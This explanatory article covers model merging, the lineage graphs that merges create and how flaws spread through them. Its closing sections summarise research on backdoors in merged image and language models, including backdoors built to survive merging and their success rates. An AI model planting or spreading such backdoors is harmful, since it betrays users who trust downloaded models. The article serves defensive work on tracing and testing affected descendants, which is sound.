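# Merged AI models with several parents: how flaws spread through them and how to find every affected descendant

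## Model merging and family graphs with several parents

Model merging makes a new AI model by combining the weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. The result, called a merge, has several parents. People also merge merges, so the ancestry of published models forms a network in which lines of descent split and rejoin. When someone discloses a flaw in a published model, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), users of related models need to know whether their models might have it too. This network of ancestry makes that already difficult question harder to answer.

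### Models and the ways people derive them

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights step by step. A model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes. A pretrained model has been trained from scratch on a large general dataset. Pretraining is the expensive step, and only a small number of organisations do it (*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026). *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, at 2 to 3 million dollars.

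Nearly everyone else starts from somebody's pretrained model. To make a fine-tune, a developer continues training the model on a smaller dataset for one task or style, which changes the weights slightly. To make an adapter, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small additional set, which users download as a separate file and load on top of the original. The adapter needs the exact model it was trained on, and its behaviour with any other version is undefined. A quantized copy stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, so it needs less memory and runs faster. One quantized copy of Mistral-7B takes up 4.4 gigabytes.

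A merge is a model whose weights are computed from the weights of two or more existing models. In the simplest case, each weight in the merge is the mean of the weights at the same position in its parents. Averaging makes sense only if each position plays the same role in every parent, so the parents are normally fine-tunes of one pretrained model, their shared base. *Model Merging* (2026) treats a shared base as a requirement, so its experiments used 27 models that all started from Mistral-7B. Goddard and colleagues describe methods that first rearrange the neurons of separately trained networks to align them, but most merges in practice combine models from one family.

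People publish all these kinds of model on model hubs, which are websites for uploading and downloading models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A model there may have a model card, which is a document describing its uses, performance and risks. It also has metadata, a short structured record with fields such as the licence and the parent models. Publishers don't have to fill in the parent field, many leave it blank, and nobody verifies what they enter.

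### Why people merge

Merging is attractive mainly because it is cheap. It is arithmetic on existing files, so there is no training run to pay for and no training data to collect. Suppose one group has fine-tuned a model on medical text and another has fine-tuned the same base model for conversation. Training the medical model further on conversations could damage what it learned first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Merging the two models is a cheap alternative, and the BioMistral project did roughly this when it combined versions of Mistral adapted to biomedicine with versions tuned for chat. A merged model also takes no more computing power to run than a single model of the same size, whereas an ensemble has to run several models and pool their answers.

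Most language model merges are made with a few popular tools. The best known is mergekit, a free program by the engineer Charles Goddard, who had read papers on merging and found that their code was not readily available (MacCarthy, *Arcee AI + mergekit*, 2024). He designed mergekit for experiments on cheap hardware, and it became popular within months. In January 2024 Goddard joined Arcee AI, which took over the project (McQuade and Goddard, *Arcee AI and mergekit unite*, 2024).

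To use mergekit, a person writes a merge recipe, a short text file that lists the parents, the merging method and the settings. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes how the program then loads the parents, matches their tensors (the blocks in which a model file stores its weights) by name, and applies the chosen rule to each matching set. Mergekit can merge large models on a laptop without a graphics card because it holds only the tensors it currently needs in memory. The documentation of Arcee AI's *mergekit* lists fifteen methods or groups of related methods. Another command, mergekit-multi, runs several merges from one file and feeds the output of earlier ones into later ones, so a merge of merges requires only a longer recipe. The program also drafts a model card, which the user can keep, rewrite or discard.

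*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) prints two merge recipes in an appendix, each under twenty lines long. Both name Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the base and combine two models with it: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and a fine-tune identified only by the working name SFT-v1. The first recipe gives the DeepSeek model a weight of 0.2 and SFT-v1 a weight of 0.6, and the second swaps the two weights. The same parents therefore produce two different merges, so a list of parents is not enough to describe what a merge contains.

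The project's one public dispute was over its licence. In February 2025, Arcee AI moved mergekit to a licence that required large corporations and very successful startups to negotiate terms (*Meet MergeKit v0.1*). A protest version called mergekitty branched off from the last release under the old licence, and its page on PyPI, the index of Python packages, describes the change as "anti-community". Atkins (2025), in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*, conceded that even users unaffected by the new terms had to consult their lawyers. Since 31 October 2025, mergekit has again had a standard open-source licence, the LGPL v3, which permits commercial use. PyPI's *mergekit* page listed version 0.1.4 in June 2026. Hobbyists supplied much of the early enthusiasm for merging, but large firms merge models too. IBM used mergekit to make and compare candidate versions of its Granite 4.0 models, according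 to Arcee AI's *IBM Research Uses Arcee MergeKit in Granite 4.0 Model Development*.

### From a tree to a graph

A lineage graph has a node for each model and an arrow from each parent to each of its children. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, define theirs as a directed acyclic graph (DAG). "Directed" means that each link runs one way, and "acyclic" means that following the links never leads back to the starting model. Loops cannot arise as long as each node stands for one fixed set of weights, because a developer can only build on weights that already exist. A tree is a DAG in which no node has more than one parent.

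Six invented models are enough to show what a merge does to such a graph.

| Model | Origin | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Base | pretraining | none |
| Coder | fine-tuning | Base |
| Medic | fine-tuning | Base |
| Coder-Chat | fine-tuning | Coder |
| Medic-German | fine-tuning | Medic |
| Blend | merging | Coder-Chat, Medic |

The first five models form a tree. Four arrows connect them, every model except Base has one parent, and exactly one route leads from Base to each of the others. The sixth model, Blend, has two parents and so adds two arrows, whereas another fine-tune would have added one and left the graph a tree. Two routes now lead from Base to Blend, one of three steps through Coder and Coder-Chat and one of two steps through Medic, so it is unclear which generation Blend belongs to.

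If a researcher discloses a backdoor in Coder, its descendants, the models reached by following arrows downward from it, are Coder-Chat and Blend. If the backdoor is in Medic instead, the descendants are Medic-German and Blend. In a tree, these two lists could not overlap, because neither Coder nor Medic descends from the other and each model has at most one parent. Blend is on both lists, so its users have to watch for disclosures about four ancestors on two separate lines of descent.

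One of those lines is easy to lose. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) measured the shapes of model families with a method made for trees, so for that part of the study they kept only the first parent listed for each merge. This was harmless for their purpose, but someone tracing a flaw the same way would keep Blend as a child of Coder-Chat, drop the line from Medic, and tell Blend's users that a flaw in Medic did not concern them.

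### What someone tracing a flaw has to do

After a disclosure about one model, somebody, perhaps the hub or a security team at a company that runs open models, must list every model that may have inherited the flaw. A merge can pass a flaw on, dilute it or create a new one, and only tests on the merge itself can show which. Nobody can test 2.9 million repositories for every disclosed flaw, so the list narrows testing to the candidates. Horwitz and colleagues propose using a lineage graph this way for bias, so that people who know of a bias in an ancestor can apply that knowledge to its descendants.

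A list of affected descendants must go beyond the flawed model's immediate children, at least for language models. Horwitz and colleagues analysed more than 314,000 models and found that over 96% of computer vision models were one step from their root, the pretrained model they descend from, compared with only 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models were at least five steps from their root. Laufer and colleagues found lines of descent nearly 40 generations long. A model's own download count is also a poor guide to how far a flaw in it could spread. Horwitz and colleagues found that, for half of the models with any children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself.

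### How common merges are

Merges are a small share of the models on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues, who studied 1.86 million of the site's models in 2025, describe merges as "considerably more rare" than other kinds of derivative. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and built a lineage graph from the parents that publishers had declared. The graph contains 685,139 models, including 14,455 merges (about 2%), 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters and 124,908 quantized copies. There is roughly one merge for every 17 fine-tunes.

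The 2% figure is rough and could be too low or too high. Merges whose publishers declared no parents are missing from the graph, while the count includes some models that are merges only in a loose sense. Wei and colleagues cite Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose listed parents include an image encoder and a language model. Those two networks have different structures, so their weights could not be averaged, and the developers joined them as separate parts of a larger system. Counting such models does little harm when tracing flaws, since a defect in either part could still affect the whole system.

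Horwitz and colleagues mapped just over 60,000 documented models and found merging about 35 times as common in language as in computer vision. Someone tracing a flaw in a popular language model should therefore expect to find merges, which are rare among image classifiers.

The merges that do exist get a good deal of use. Horwitz and colleagues added up the downloads of each model's descendants and found that the totals for merged language models averaged 30% higher than those for siblings that were not merges. They do not claim that merging causes the difference, which could instead be because people choose strong and already popular models to merge. The cause hardly matters for exposure to flaws, because the downloads happen either way. Merges were already prominent on 15 March 2024, when Goddard and colleagues found that they made up 20% of the top 50 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard,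 a public ranking of open language models, and 34% of the top 100.

Models with several parents are few, but they have changed the shape of the whole graph. If every model had at most one parent, each separate family would have exactly one founder, the pretrained model at its top. Wei and colleagues counted 61,386 founders but only 29,362 separate families, so links from second and third parents must have joined many families together. The largest family contains 299,490 models, 43.7% of the graph. It includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, whose designs are too different for anyone to average their weights, so some of the joins must come from composite systems like Eagle2.5-8B or from mistakes in the metadata.

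Laufer and colleagues suggested that, as merging spreads, nearly all models on the hub might end up in a single connected family. If that happens, belonging to the same family will be almost no evidence that two models share a flaw. Even now, a warning to the largest family would cover nearly 300,000 models, most of which do not descend from any given flawed model. A useful search has to start at the flawed model and follow every arrow from parent to child.

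## How merging methods combine the parents' weights

An arrow from a parent to a merged model means only that the parent's weights were used in the calculation. Depending on the method, the merge may keep the parent's weight changes from fine-tuning in full, scale them down, drop most of them at random, or remove them wherever other parents' changes outweigh them.

### The change from the base

Most methods work on the changes that fine-tuning made to a parent's weights, not on the full weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called these changes the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. The task vector equals the fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the shared base, position by position. Each entry is the parent's change at one position, and adding the whole vector to the base gives the fine-tuned model again.

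One weight is enough to compare the methods. Suppose it is 1.00 in the base, 1.20 in parent A and 0.90 in parent B, so A's change is +0.20 and B's is −0.10. Real changes are much smaller. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that they usually stay within 0.002. In the formulas below, b is the weight's value in the base, w₁ to wₙ are its values in the n parents, and d₁ to dₙ are the parents' changes (each d = w − b). The coefficients that the recipe gives the parents are c₁ to cₙ, and m is the merged value.

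### Averaging: linear and slerp

Linear averaging is the simplest method:

m = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ, where the coefficients add up to 1

With equal coefficients, the example gives (1.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 1.05. Because the coefficients add up to 1, adding half of each parent's change to the base gives the same result (1.00 + 0.10 − 0.05). An equal average of ten parents keeps a tenth of each one's change. A recipe's coefficients don't have to add up to 1 as written. In a linear merge, mergekit by default divides each coefficient by their total, so 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.25 and 0.75.

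Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, use the shared base to explain why a model can still work with all its changes halved. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way, so fine-tunes of one base stay in the same region of low loss (loss is the measure of error that training reduces). They give a bound for two parents, under which the averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between the parents' weights, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound is therefore tighter when the parents are closer together.

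Some averaging methods use a separate coefficient for every weight. Fisher-weighted averaging, for example, gives more influence to the parent whose output is more sensitive to that weight. Measuring this sensitivity requires sample data for each parent, which people who merge downloaded models often lack.

Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation, addresses a side effect of averaging. If two lists of numbers point in different directions, their average is shorter than the parents were, and this shrinkage can degrade the model. Slerp instead moves along an arc from one parent to the other. For two parents A and B, each a whole block of weights, and a setting t between 0 and 1, the formula is:

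slerp = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × B

Here Ω is the angle between A and B. Halfway along the arc, both coefficients equal 1 / (2 cos(Ω/2)). Each is 0.71 if the parents are at right angles, but very close to 0.5 if the angle is small, as it normally is between fine-tunes of one base. With a small angle, the example weight is again about 1.05. The merging tool of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep learning framework, switches to plain linear interpolation when the cosine of the angle exceeds 0.9995. The angle is then below about 1.8 degrees, and the two methods give practically the same result.

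Slerp combines exactly two models, and mergekit requires the user to label one of them `base_model`. Setting t to 0 returns that model and setting t to 1 returns the other. The label is misleading for anyone tracing descent, because the labeled model is one of the two parents and need not be the pretrained model they descend from.

### Adding the changes: task arithmetic

Task arithmetic, the method that Ilharco and colleagues proposed, adds the parents' changes to the base:

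m = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The coefficients can add up to any number. If both are 1, the example weight becomes 1.00 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 1.10. Each change is added in full, and B's partly cancels A's only because it has the opposite sign. If B had left this weight unchanged, the merged weight would equal A's. If every coefficient is 1/n, task arithmetic is the same as equal averaging.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on eight image classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. When they added the task vectors of two tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. When they added all eight, it kept 91.2%. They also found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles, which helps explain why adding one disturbs the others so little.

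A coefficient can also be negative. The same researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the toxic share of its outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and the share fell to 0.8%. A lineage graph would show the same arrow from the toxic model to the cleaned one as from any other parent, even though the merge used the toxic model to reduce toxicity.

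### Choosing between changes: TIES

Adding the parents' weight changes together works less well as the number of parents grows. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) attributed this to two kinds of interference: small changes that matter to no task weaken the large ones that do, and changes with opposite signs cancel out. Their method, TIES, addresses both in three steps.

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the k% of changes with the largest size and set the rest to zero.
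2. Elect a sign: at each position, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the sum wins.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by a scaling factor λ and add it to the base.

With no trimming and λ at 1, the merged weight in the example is 1.20. The changes +0.20 and −0.10 add up to +0.10, so the method keeps only positive changes at this position. It therefore discards B's change and averages A's alone, which gives +0.20.

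Adding a third parent, C, with the value 0.85 introduces a change of −0.15. The sum of the changes becomes −0.05, so TIES selects the negative sign. It then averages −0.10 and −0.15, which gives a merged weight of 0.875. TIES discards A's change, although it is still the largest of the three. Whether TIES keeps a parent's change therefore depends on which other models are in the merge.

The election picks the sign with the larger total change, even if fewer parents have that sign. With changes of +0.20, −0.10 and −0.04, the positive sign wins because 0.20 is larger than the negative total of 0.14. Implementations can differ, and PaddlePaddle's tool lets the user choose between summing the changes and counting the parents.

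Trimming removes most of the changes before the election. Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the top 20%, because across eleven tasks the trimmed models performed about as well as the untrimmed ones. Step 3 leaves zeros out of the average, so the remaining changes can reach the merged model at full strength. On T5-Large, a language model from Google, TIES merges scored 76.9 on average, against 73.3 for task arithmetic and 59.6 for simple averaging. All three scored below the separate fine-tunes, which scored 88.8.

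A merge can lose more of one parent's skill than another's. The model card of *Chimera-1*, a TIES merge of two specialists built on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, reports scores for each specialist's skill. On Roman numerals, the base model scored 76%, the specialist 98% and the merge 89%, so the merge kept 13 of the 22 points the specialist had gained. On operations with letters, the scores were 45%, 75% and 71%, so the merge kept 26 of the 30 points gained.

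### Dropping changes at random: DARE

DARE ("drop and rescale") sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. Mergekit users set the density, 1 − p, which is the expected share of changes that remain.

At a density of 0.5, A's change of +0.20 becomes either 0 or +0.40, and B's change of −0.10 becomes either 0 or −0.20. Merging these changes by task arithmetic with coefficients of 1 gives a weight of 1.00, 1.40, 0.80 or 1.20, each with a probability of one in four. The average of these four values is 1.10, the weight that task arithmetic gives without DARE.

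Yu and colleagues use that average to explain the method. The expected value of a change d after dropping and rescaling is p × 0 + (1 − p) × d/(1 − p) = d. Each output of a typical layer is a sum of many weights multiplied by inputs, so its expected value stays the same too. Dropping only 30% or 40% of the changes without rescaling noticeably harmed the models. DARE, which rescales, could remove 90% with little effect on performance, and up to 99% in models with 70 billion weights.

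The argument covers only the average. DARE also adds variance to each weight, equal to d² × p/(1 − p), which is d² when p is 0.5 and 99 times d² when p is 0.99. Because this variance grows with the square of the change d, larger changes add much more noise. This fits another finding in the DARE paper, that the method fails on models whose developers continued pretraining on large amounts of new text, where changes can reach about 0.03.

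DARE only thins task vectors, so it needs another method to combine them. Mergekit offers `dare_linear`, which adds them up, and `dare_ties`, which also applies the sign election from TIES. DARE chooses which entries to drop at random, so two runs of the same recipe produce different weights unless they use the same random seed.

Several newer methods use different rules for choosing which weight changes to keep. DELLA drops changes at random, with a probability that depends on their size, and Model Breadcrumbs removes both the smallest and the largest changes. Arcee Fusion, which Arcee AI used internally before releasing it in 2025, scores the importance of each difference between two models. It copies a difference into the base model only if its score exceeds the median by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores.

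### Copying whole parts: layer stacking and mixtures of experts

Layer stacking, which mergekit calls `passthrough`, copies layers from the parents without changing their weights. A language model is a stack of layers that process text one after another, and this method arranges the copied layers into a new stack. Hobbyists call the results frankenmerges. A sample recipe from the AI company Deci uses the first 24 layers of orca_mini_v3_13b followed by the last 20 layers of Platypus2-13B. The merge has 44 layers, while each parent has 40.

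A copied layer keeps all of the parent's changes at full strength, while the changes in any layer left out are lost entirely. The example weight would be 1.20 or 0.90, depending on which parent's layer the recipe uses. If the recipe uses the same layer from both parents, as Deci's does for four layers, the merge contains both values at different depths.

A mixture-of-experts model has several versions, called experts, of the feed-forward blocks in its layers, plus a small router that selects which experts to run for each piece of text. Arcee AI's mergekit-moe script builds such a model from several ordinary ones, for immediate use or further training. The script copies each parent's feed-forward blocks whole, as one expert. It takes all other parts except the router from a single base model, including the attention blocks that relate words to one another. The router doesn't come from any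 of the parents, and users can set it up by supplying sample prompts for each expert.

The merged model therefore keeps all of a parent's feed-forward changes, but they have an effect only when the router selects that parent's expert. It loses the parent's attention changes unless that parent is also the base model. If the example weight were in a feed-forward block, the merged model would keep both 1.20 and 0.90 in separate experts, but in an attention block it would keep only the base model's value.

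### How much of a parent is in a merge

It is hard to tell from the number of parents how much of any one of them survives. A task arithmetic merge of eight parents with coefficients of 1 contains all eight sets of changes in full. By contrast, trinhkhng made *ties_Merged_Qwen2-0.5B_0.2* by applying TIES to a single fine-tune of the small model Qwen2-0.5B, with a density of 0.5 and a scaling factor of 0.2. The merge contains a fifth of that fine-tune's change at half of the positions and none at the others.

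The contribution share is a better measure where it applies. It is the fraction of a merged model's weights that a linear recipe assigns to a given parent. In a linear average, it is exactly the parent's coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients. A and B each have a 50% share in the merge that gave 1.05.

For task arithmetic, the formula needs rearranging first:

m = (1 − c₁ − … − cₙ)b + c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ

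If A and B each have a coefficient of 0.4, each has a 40% share and the base has the remaining 20%. If each has a coefficient of 1, each has a 100% share and the base has −100%, so the shares no longer describe parts of a whole. Coefficients often add up to more than 1, because the usual recommendation for task arithmetic is 0.4 for every parent, and three or more parents then total more than 1. In these cases the coefficient is more useful than the share, because it is still the factor by which the method multiplies the parent's change.

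| Method | One parent's change | Example weight | Contribution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | shrinks in proportion to its coefficient | 1.05 | exact |
| Slerp | shrinks in almost the same way | about 1.05 | approximate, and very close for similar parents |
| Task arithmetic | enters in full, times its coefficient | 1.10 | exact if coefficients are positive and add up to 1 or less |
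| DARE with task arithmetic | drops out or grows, at random | 0.80, 1.00, 1.20 or 1.40 | approximate: right on average, wrong for single weights |
| TIES, alone or after DARE | survives or vanishes, depending on the other parents | 1.20 (TIES alone) | meaningless |
| Layer stacking | complete in copied layers, absent elsewhere | 1.20 or 0.90 | exact as a count of copied weights |
| Mixture of experts | complete in feed-forward blocks, otherwise absent | both, in separate experts | a count of weights, with little bearing on behaviour |

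For TIES and selective methods such as Arcee Fusion, the recipe alone is not enough to calculate each parent's share of the merged model, because the result depends on the values of all the parents' weights. Calculating the shares would require comparing the finished merge with those weights.

Even an exact share may apply to only part of a model. In mergekit, a coefficient can be a list of values, and the program interpolates between them from the first layer to the last. For example, a recipe uploaded by chargoddard, the Hugging Face account of mergekit's creator, gives Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B the coefficients 0.00, 0.00, 0.15, 0.75 and 0.90. The average across all layers is about 0.34, but Nvidia's model contributes nothing to the first quarter of the layers and dominates the last quarter. Users can also set coefficients by tensor name, such as one for attention blocks and another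 for the rest.

Parents with equal shares can still have unequal influence. Suppose two parents each have a share of 50%, but fine-tuning changed a weight by 0.20 in one and by 0.02 in the other. The first moves the merged weight by 0.10 and the second by 0.01. According to Song and Zheng, such gaps arise when developers fine-tune for different lengths of time, on different amounts of data or at different learning rates, and the parent with the larger changes can then overwhelm the others. *DisTaC* (2025) identifies unequal task vector sizes as one of two conditions that particularly harm merges. The other is low confidence in the parents' predictions. Anyone ranking merges by their exposure to a flawed parent should therefore consider the size of that parent's task vector as well as its coefficient.

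### The parts that are not averaged

A published model also includes files that a formula can't average, so a merge needs one working version of each. The tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. The chat template wraps the user's messages in the markers the model saw in training. The configuration file lists structural facts such as the number of layers.

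The tokenizer matters most for the weights because a language model's embedding matrix, its first block of weights, has one row per token. If a developer added tokens to one parent, its rows no longer match those of the other parents. Mergekit lets the user keep the tokenizer of the base model or another named model, or build one from the union of all the vocabularies. It then adjusts every parent's matrix to the chosen vocabulary. Where a parent lacks a token, mergekit fills in the base model's row. If the base model lacks it too, mergekit uses the row from the only parent that has the token, or the average of the rows if several do. The merging method then combines the matrices as usual.

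Under these rules, merging does not dilute every row. If only one parent has a token, all the others receive a copy of its row, so averaging leaves the row unchanged, however small that parent's coefficient. Users can also manually assign any token a row from a particular parent.

According to Arcee AI's 2024 documentation, when a recipe had no tokenizer setting, mergekit copied the base model's tokenizer, or the first listed model's if there was no base. It also cut all the embedding matrices to the size of the smallest, which could delete rows for added tokens. For the configuration file, mergekit starts from the base model's or the first model's and then corrects entries such as the number of layers.

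Users can name a built-in chat template, write their own, or choose `auto`, which selects the template most common among the parents. One parent can therefore supply a merge's entire tokenizer or chat template even if its contribution share is near zero.

### A real recipe, line by line

*Legion V2.1 LLaMa 70B* is a merge for creative writing and role play, published on Hugging Face by the user Tarek07. Its model card credits twenty source models, which Tarek07 first combined into five intermediate models. The recipe for the final merge lists only the five intermediate models.

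| Line in the recipe | Effect |
|---|---|
| `models` | opens the list of models to combine, each as a whole and not by layers |
| `model` (five times) | names L2-MERGE2a, L2-MERGE4, L-BASE-V1, L2-MERGE3 and L2-MERGE1 |
| `weight: 0.20` (under each model) | sets that model's coefficient, which mergekit calls a weight |
| `density: 0.5` (under each model) | keeps each change with a probability of one half and doubles it if kept |
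| `merge_method: dare_ties` | selects DARE's random dropping, followed by the TIES sign election |
| `base_model` | names L-BASE-V1 as the model from which to measure changes |
| `normalize: false` | uses each 0.20 as it stands, without dividing by a total |
| `out_dtype: bfloat16` | saves every weight as a 16-bit number |
| `chat_template: llama3` | selects the built-in template for Meta's Llama 3 models |
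| `tokenizer`, with `source: base` | copies the tokenizer of L-BASE-V1 |

Only four of the five models listed in this recipe contribute changes, although each has a coefficient of 0.20. L-BASE-V1 is also the base, so its difference from itself is zero and its coefficient has no effect. If the recipe used plain task arithmetic, L-BASE-V1 would still end up with a 20% share, because the other four coefficients add up to 0.80 and leave 0.20 for the base.

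Dropping and voting upset this balance. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in L-BASE-V1, 1.20 in one of the other models, 0.90 in another and 1.00 in the remaining two. Plain task arithmetic would give 1.02. Under `dare_ties`, a change of +0.20 that survives the random draw doubles to +0.40, and the coefficient reduces it to +0.08. A surviving change of −0.10 becomes −0.04. If both survive, the vote keeps the positive change and discards the negative one. The merged weight is 1.08 half of the time, 0.96 a quarter of the time and 1.00 a quarter of the time, an average of 1.03. At about one position in sixteen, the random draw drops all four changes, so Legion has exactly the weight of L-BASE-V1.

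The card describes L-BASE-V1 as an "uncensored" model that Tarek07 built for this merge, so the changes in this recipe are relative to another derivative, not to the Llama model behind them all. The other models in the list have their own histories. *L2 MERGE1*, for example, is a `della_linear` merge of models such as Negative_LLAMA_70B, with a density of 0.7 and a union of its parents' vocabularies. Negative_LLAMA_70B is one of the twenty models credited on Legion's card, but it does not appear in Legion's recipe, so calculating its share in Legion requires multiplying through both recipes.

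## Which flaws survive a single merge

Whether a merge inherits a parent's flaw depends first on where the flaw is. Merging formulas act on weights, so they can weaken a backdoor, but they have no effect on a licence term or a Python file. A merge inherits a flaw outside the weights either completely or not at all, and checking the merge's own files and documents is often enough to tell which. For a flaw in the weights, someone has to measure how much of the flaw survives, and results so far range from 0% to 100%.

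### Where a flaw can sit

| Location | Example | What a merge does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a backdoor, lost safety training | mixes it with the other parents' weights |
| Tokenizer or chat template | a template that adds a hidden instruction to every conversation | copies it whole or drops it |
| Files and code | a weight file that runs a program when someone opens it | averaging cannot carry it, but copying files can |
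| Training data | test questions from a public benchmark, private records | cannot undo the training |
| Licence | a ban on commercial use | cannot remove it |

The recipe usually shows whether a flaw in a parent's tokenizer or chat template reaches the merged model. Legion V2.1, for example, takes its tokenizer from L-BASE-V1, so it would inherit a tokenizer defect in full from that model and not at all from the other four listed models. It would not inherit a bad chat template from any of the five, because its recipe uses a built-in one. If the recipe used the `auto` setting instead, a bad template would reach Legion only if it were the most common among the five. If a merge's recipe is missing, anyone can compare its template with the flawed one without running either model. A defect in the embedding row of a token that only one parent has also reaches the merge undiluted, even though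 the row is part of the weights.

Unsafe files first threaten the person who makes the merge. Older PyTorch weight files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions the computer executes when it opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels. A merging program has to open the parents' files, but it uses only their tensors in its formulas and writes the results to new files, so averaging doesn't pass on hidden instructions.

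Custom code is harder to leave behind, because some models run only with Python files from their own repository. A merge of such models normally has the same structure, so it needs the same code. If the publisher copies the parent's Python files, any malicious lines in them are copied too. Whether this happens can depend on the merging tool, its settings and what the publisher uploads by hand. Knowing a merge's parents is therefore only weak evidence of whether it contains malicious code, but scanning the merge's own files is quick.

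Problems with training data and licences stay with a merge whatever its recipe. If a developer trained one parent on a benchmark's test questions, the merge's score on that benchmark is suspect too. Merging may weaken the parent's memorised answers, but it is hard to show that it has. A parent's licence conditions don't shrink with its share of the merge either, though a lawyer would need to judge how far they bind the merge's publisher when that share is only 5%.

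### Ordinary backdoors usually fade

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, here the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The first measurements for merges were on image classifiers. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) merged six fine-tunes of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Each was fine-tuned for a different classification task, and one had a backdoor triggered by a patch covering 1% of the image.

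They first tried four older kinds of backdoor, which had succeeded on 89% to 100% of triggered images in the parent. Across five merging methods and two choices of flawed parent, none succeeded on more than 29% in the merged model, and three of the four stayed below 9%. The simplest kind, BadNets, fell from 100% to 5% or less. Merges without a backdoored parent put up to 0.4% of triggered images in the attacker's class by mistake, so some of the weakened backdoors were hard to tell from ordinary error.

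Later experiments had similar results. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three fine-tunes of the language model Llama-3-8B, and the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell from 100% to 0% under all four merging methods they tried. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) combined one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones trained for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The ordinary backdoor then succeeded on 0.2% or 0.3% of triggered images, depending on the task.

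To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues varied the flawed parent's coefficient and recorded the features, the internal numbers from which CLIP picks a class. At a coefficient of 1, all images with the trigger had similar features, and the model put them in the attacker's class. As the coefficient fell towards 0, the features spread out again according to what each image showed. Their task arithmetic merges used a coefficient of 0.3. At that level, a backdoor can stop working while still present in the weights, because it is too weak to outweigh the rest of the image.

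Merging can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, even one that wasn't designed to survive it. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor designed for CLIP's type of image model into two of six parent models, both of which classify aerial and satellite images. With the most accurate merging method, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on those two parents' tasks and more than 35% of the time on average across all six. The success rate also rose on reading house numbers, a task from a clean parent.

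Both the backdoor and the number of flawed parents differed from those in the earlier work, so a comparison can't show which mattered more. Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Newer merging methods try to preserve the changes that make each parent good at its own task, and those changes may include a backdoor. If so, a method that preserves more of the parents' skill can also preserve more of their flaws.

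### Backdoors made to survive merging

An attacker who expects others to merge a model can give it a backdoor designed to survive merging. Researchers have built such backdoors to measure the danger, and most of them do survive.

| Experiment | Merge | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor made for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 CLIP models, 1 flawed | under 30%, mostly under 10% | 97% to nearly 100% |
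| Yang and colleagues | 6 CLIP models, 2 flawed | over 70% on the flawed tasks | not tested here |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 Llama-3-8B models, 1 flawed | 0% | 92% to 100% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 10 CLIP models, 1 flawed | 0.2% to 0.3% | 27% to 84%, and 97% to nearly 100% for a stronger version |

The BadMerging backdoor weakened only slightly as the number of parents grew. In task arithmetic merges, it succeeded on every triggered image with two parents and on 93% with eight. Its success rate was about 8 to 10 points lower in the largest version of CLIP that Zhang and colleagues tested.

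A variant of it could also affect tasks that the flawed parent had never learned. In one test, the flawed parent recognised everyday objects and a clean parent recognised car models. When the trigger was in the picture, the merged model labelled 96% of the cars as an Acura RL. Tests of the flawed parent on its own task would not have revealed this.

In language models, the choice of merging method made only a modest difference. In Yuan and colleagues' merges, the backdoor succeeded every time under task arithmetic, about 94% of the time under DARE, 95% to 97% under DELLA, and 92% to 93% under Model Breadcrumbs. The last three methods drop some of each parent's changes, so dropping changes evidently does not remove a backdoor built to withstand it. The trigger worked about as well on the two tasks from clean parents as on the flawed parent's own task. Adding parents, up to six in all, left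 the success rate at 100%.

The backdoor rarely worked when the flawed parent's share of the merge was very low, but a share of 0.2 was enough for a high success rate, well below the third each parent would have in an equal merge. When two of the parents had different backdoors with different triggers, both still worked in the merged model. A merge can therefore inherit flaws from several parents, and a user who has dealt with one disclosed backdoor may still have another in the same model.

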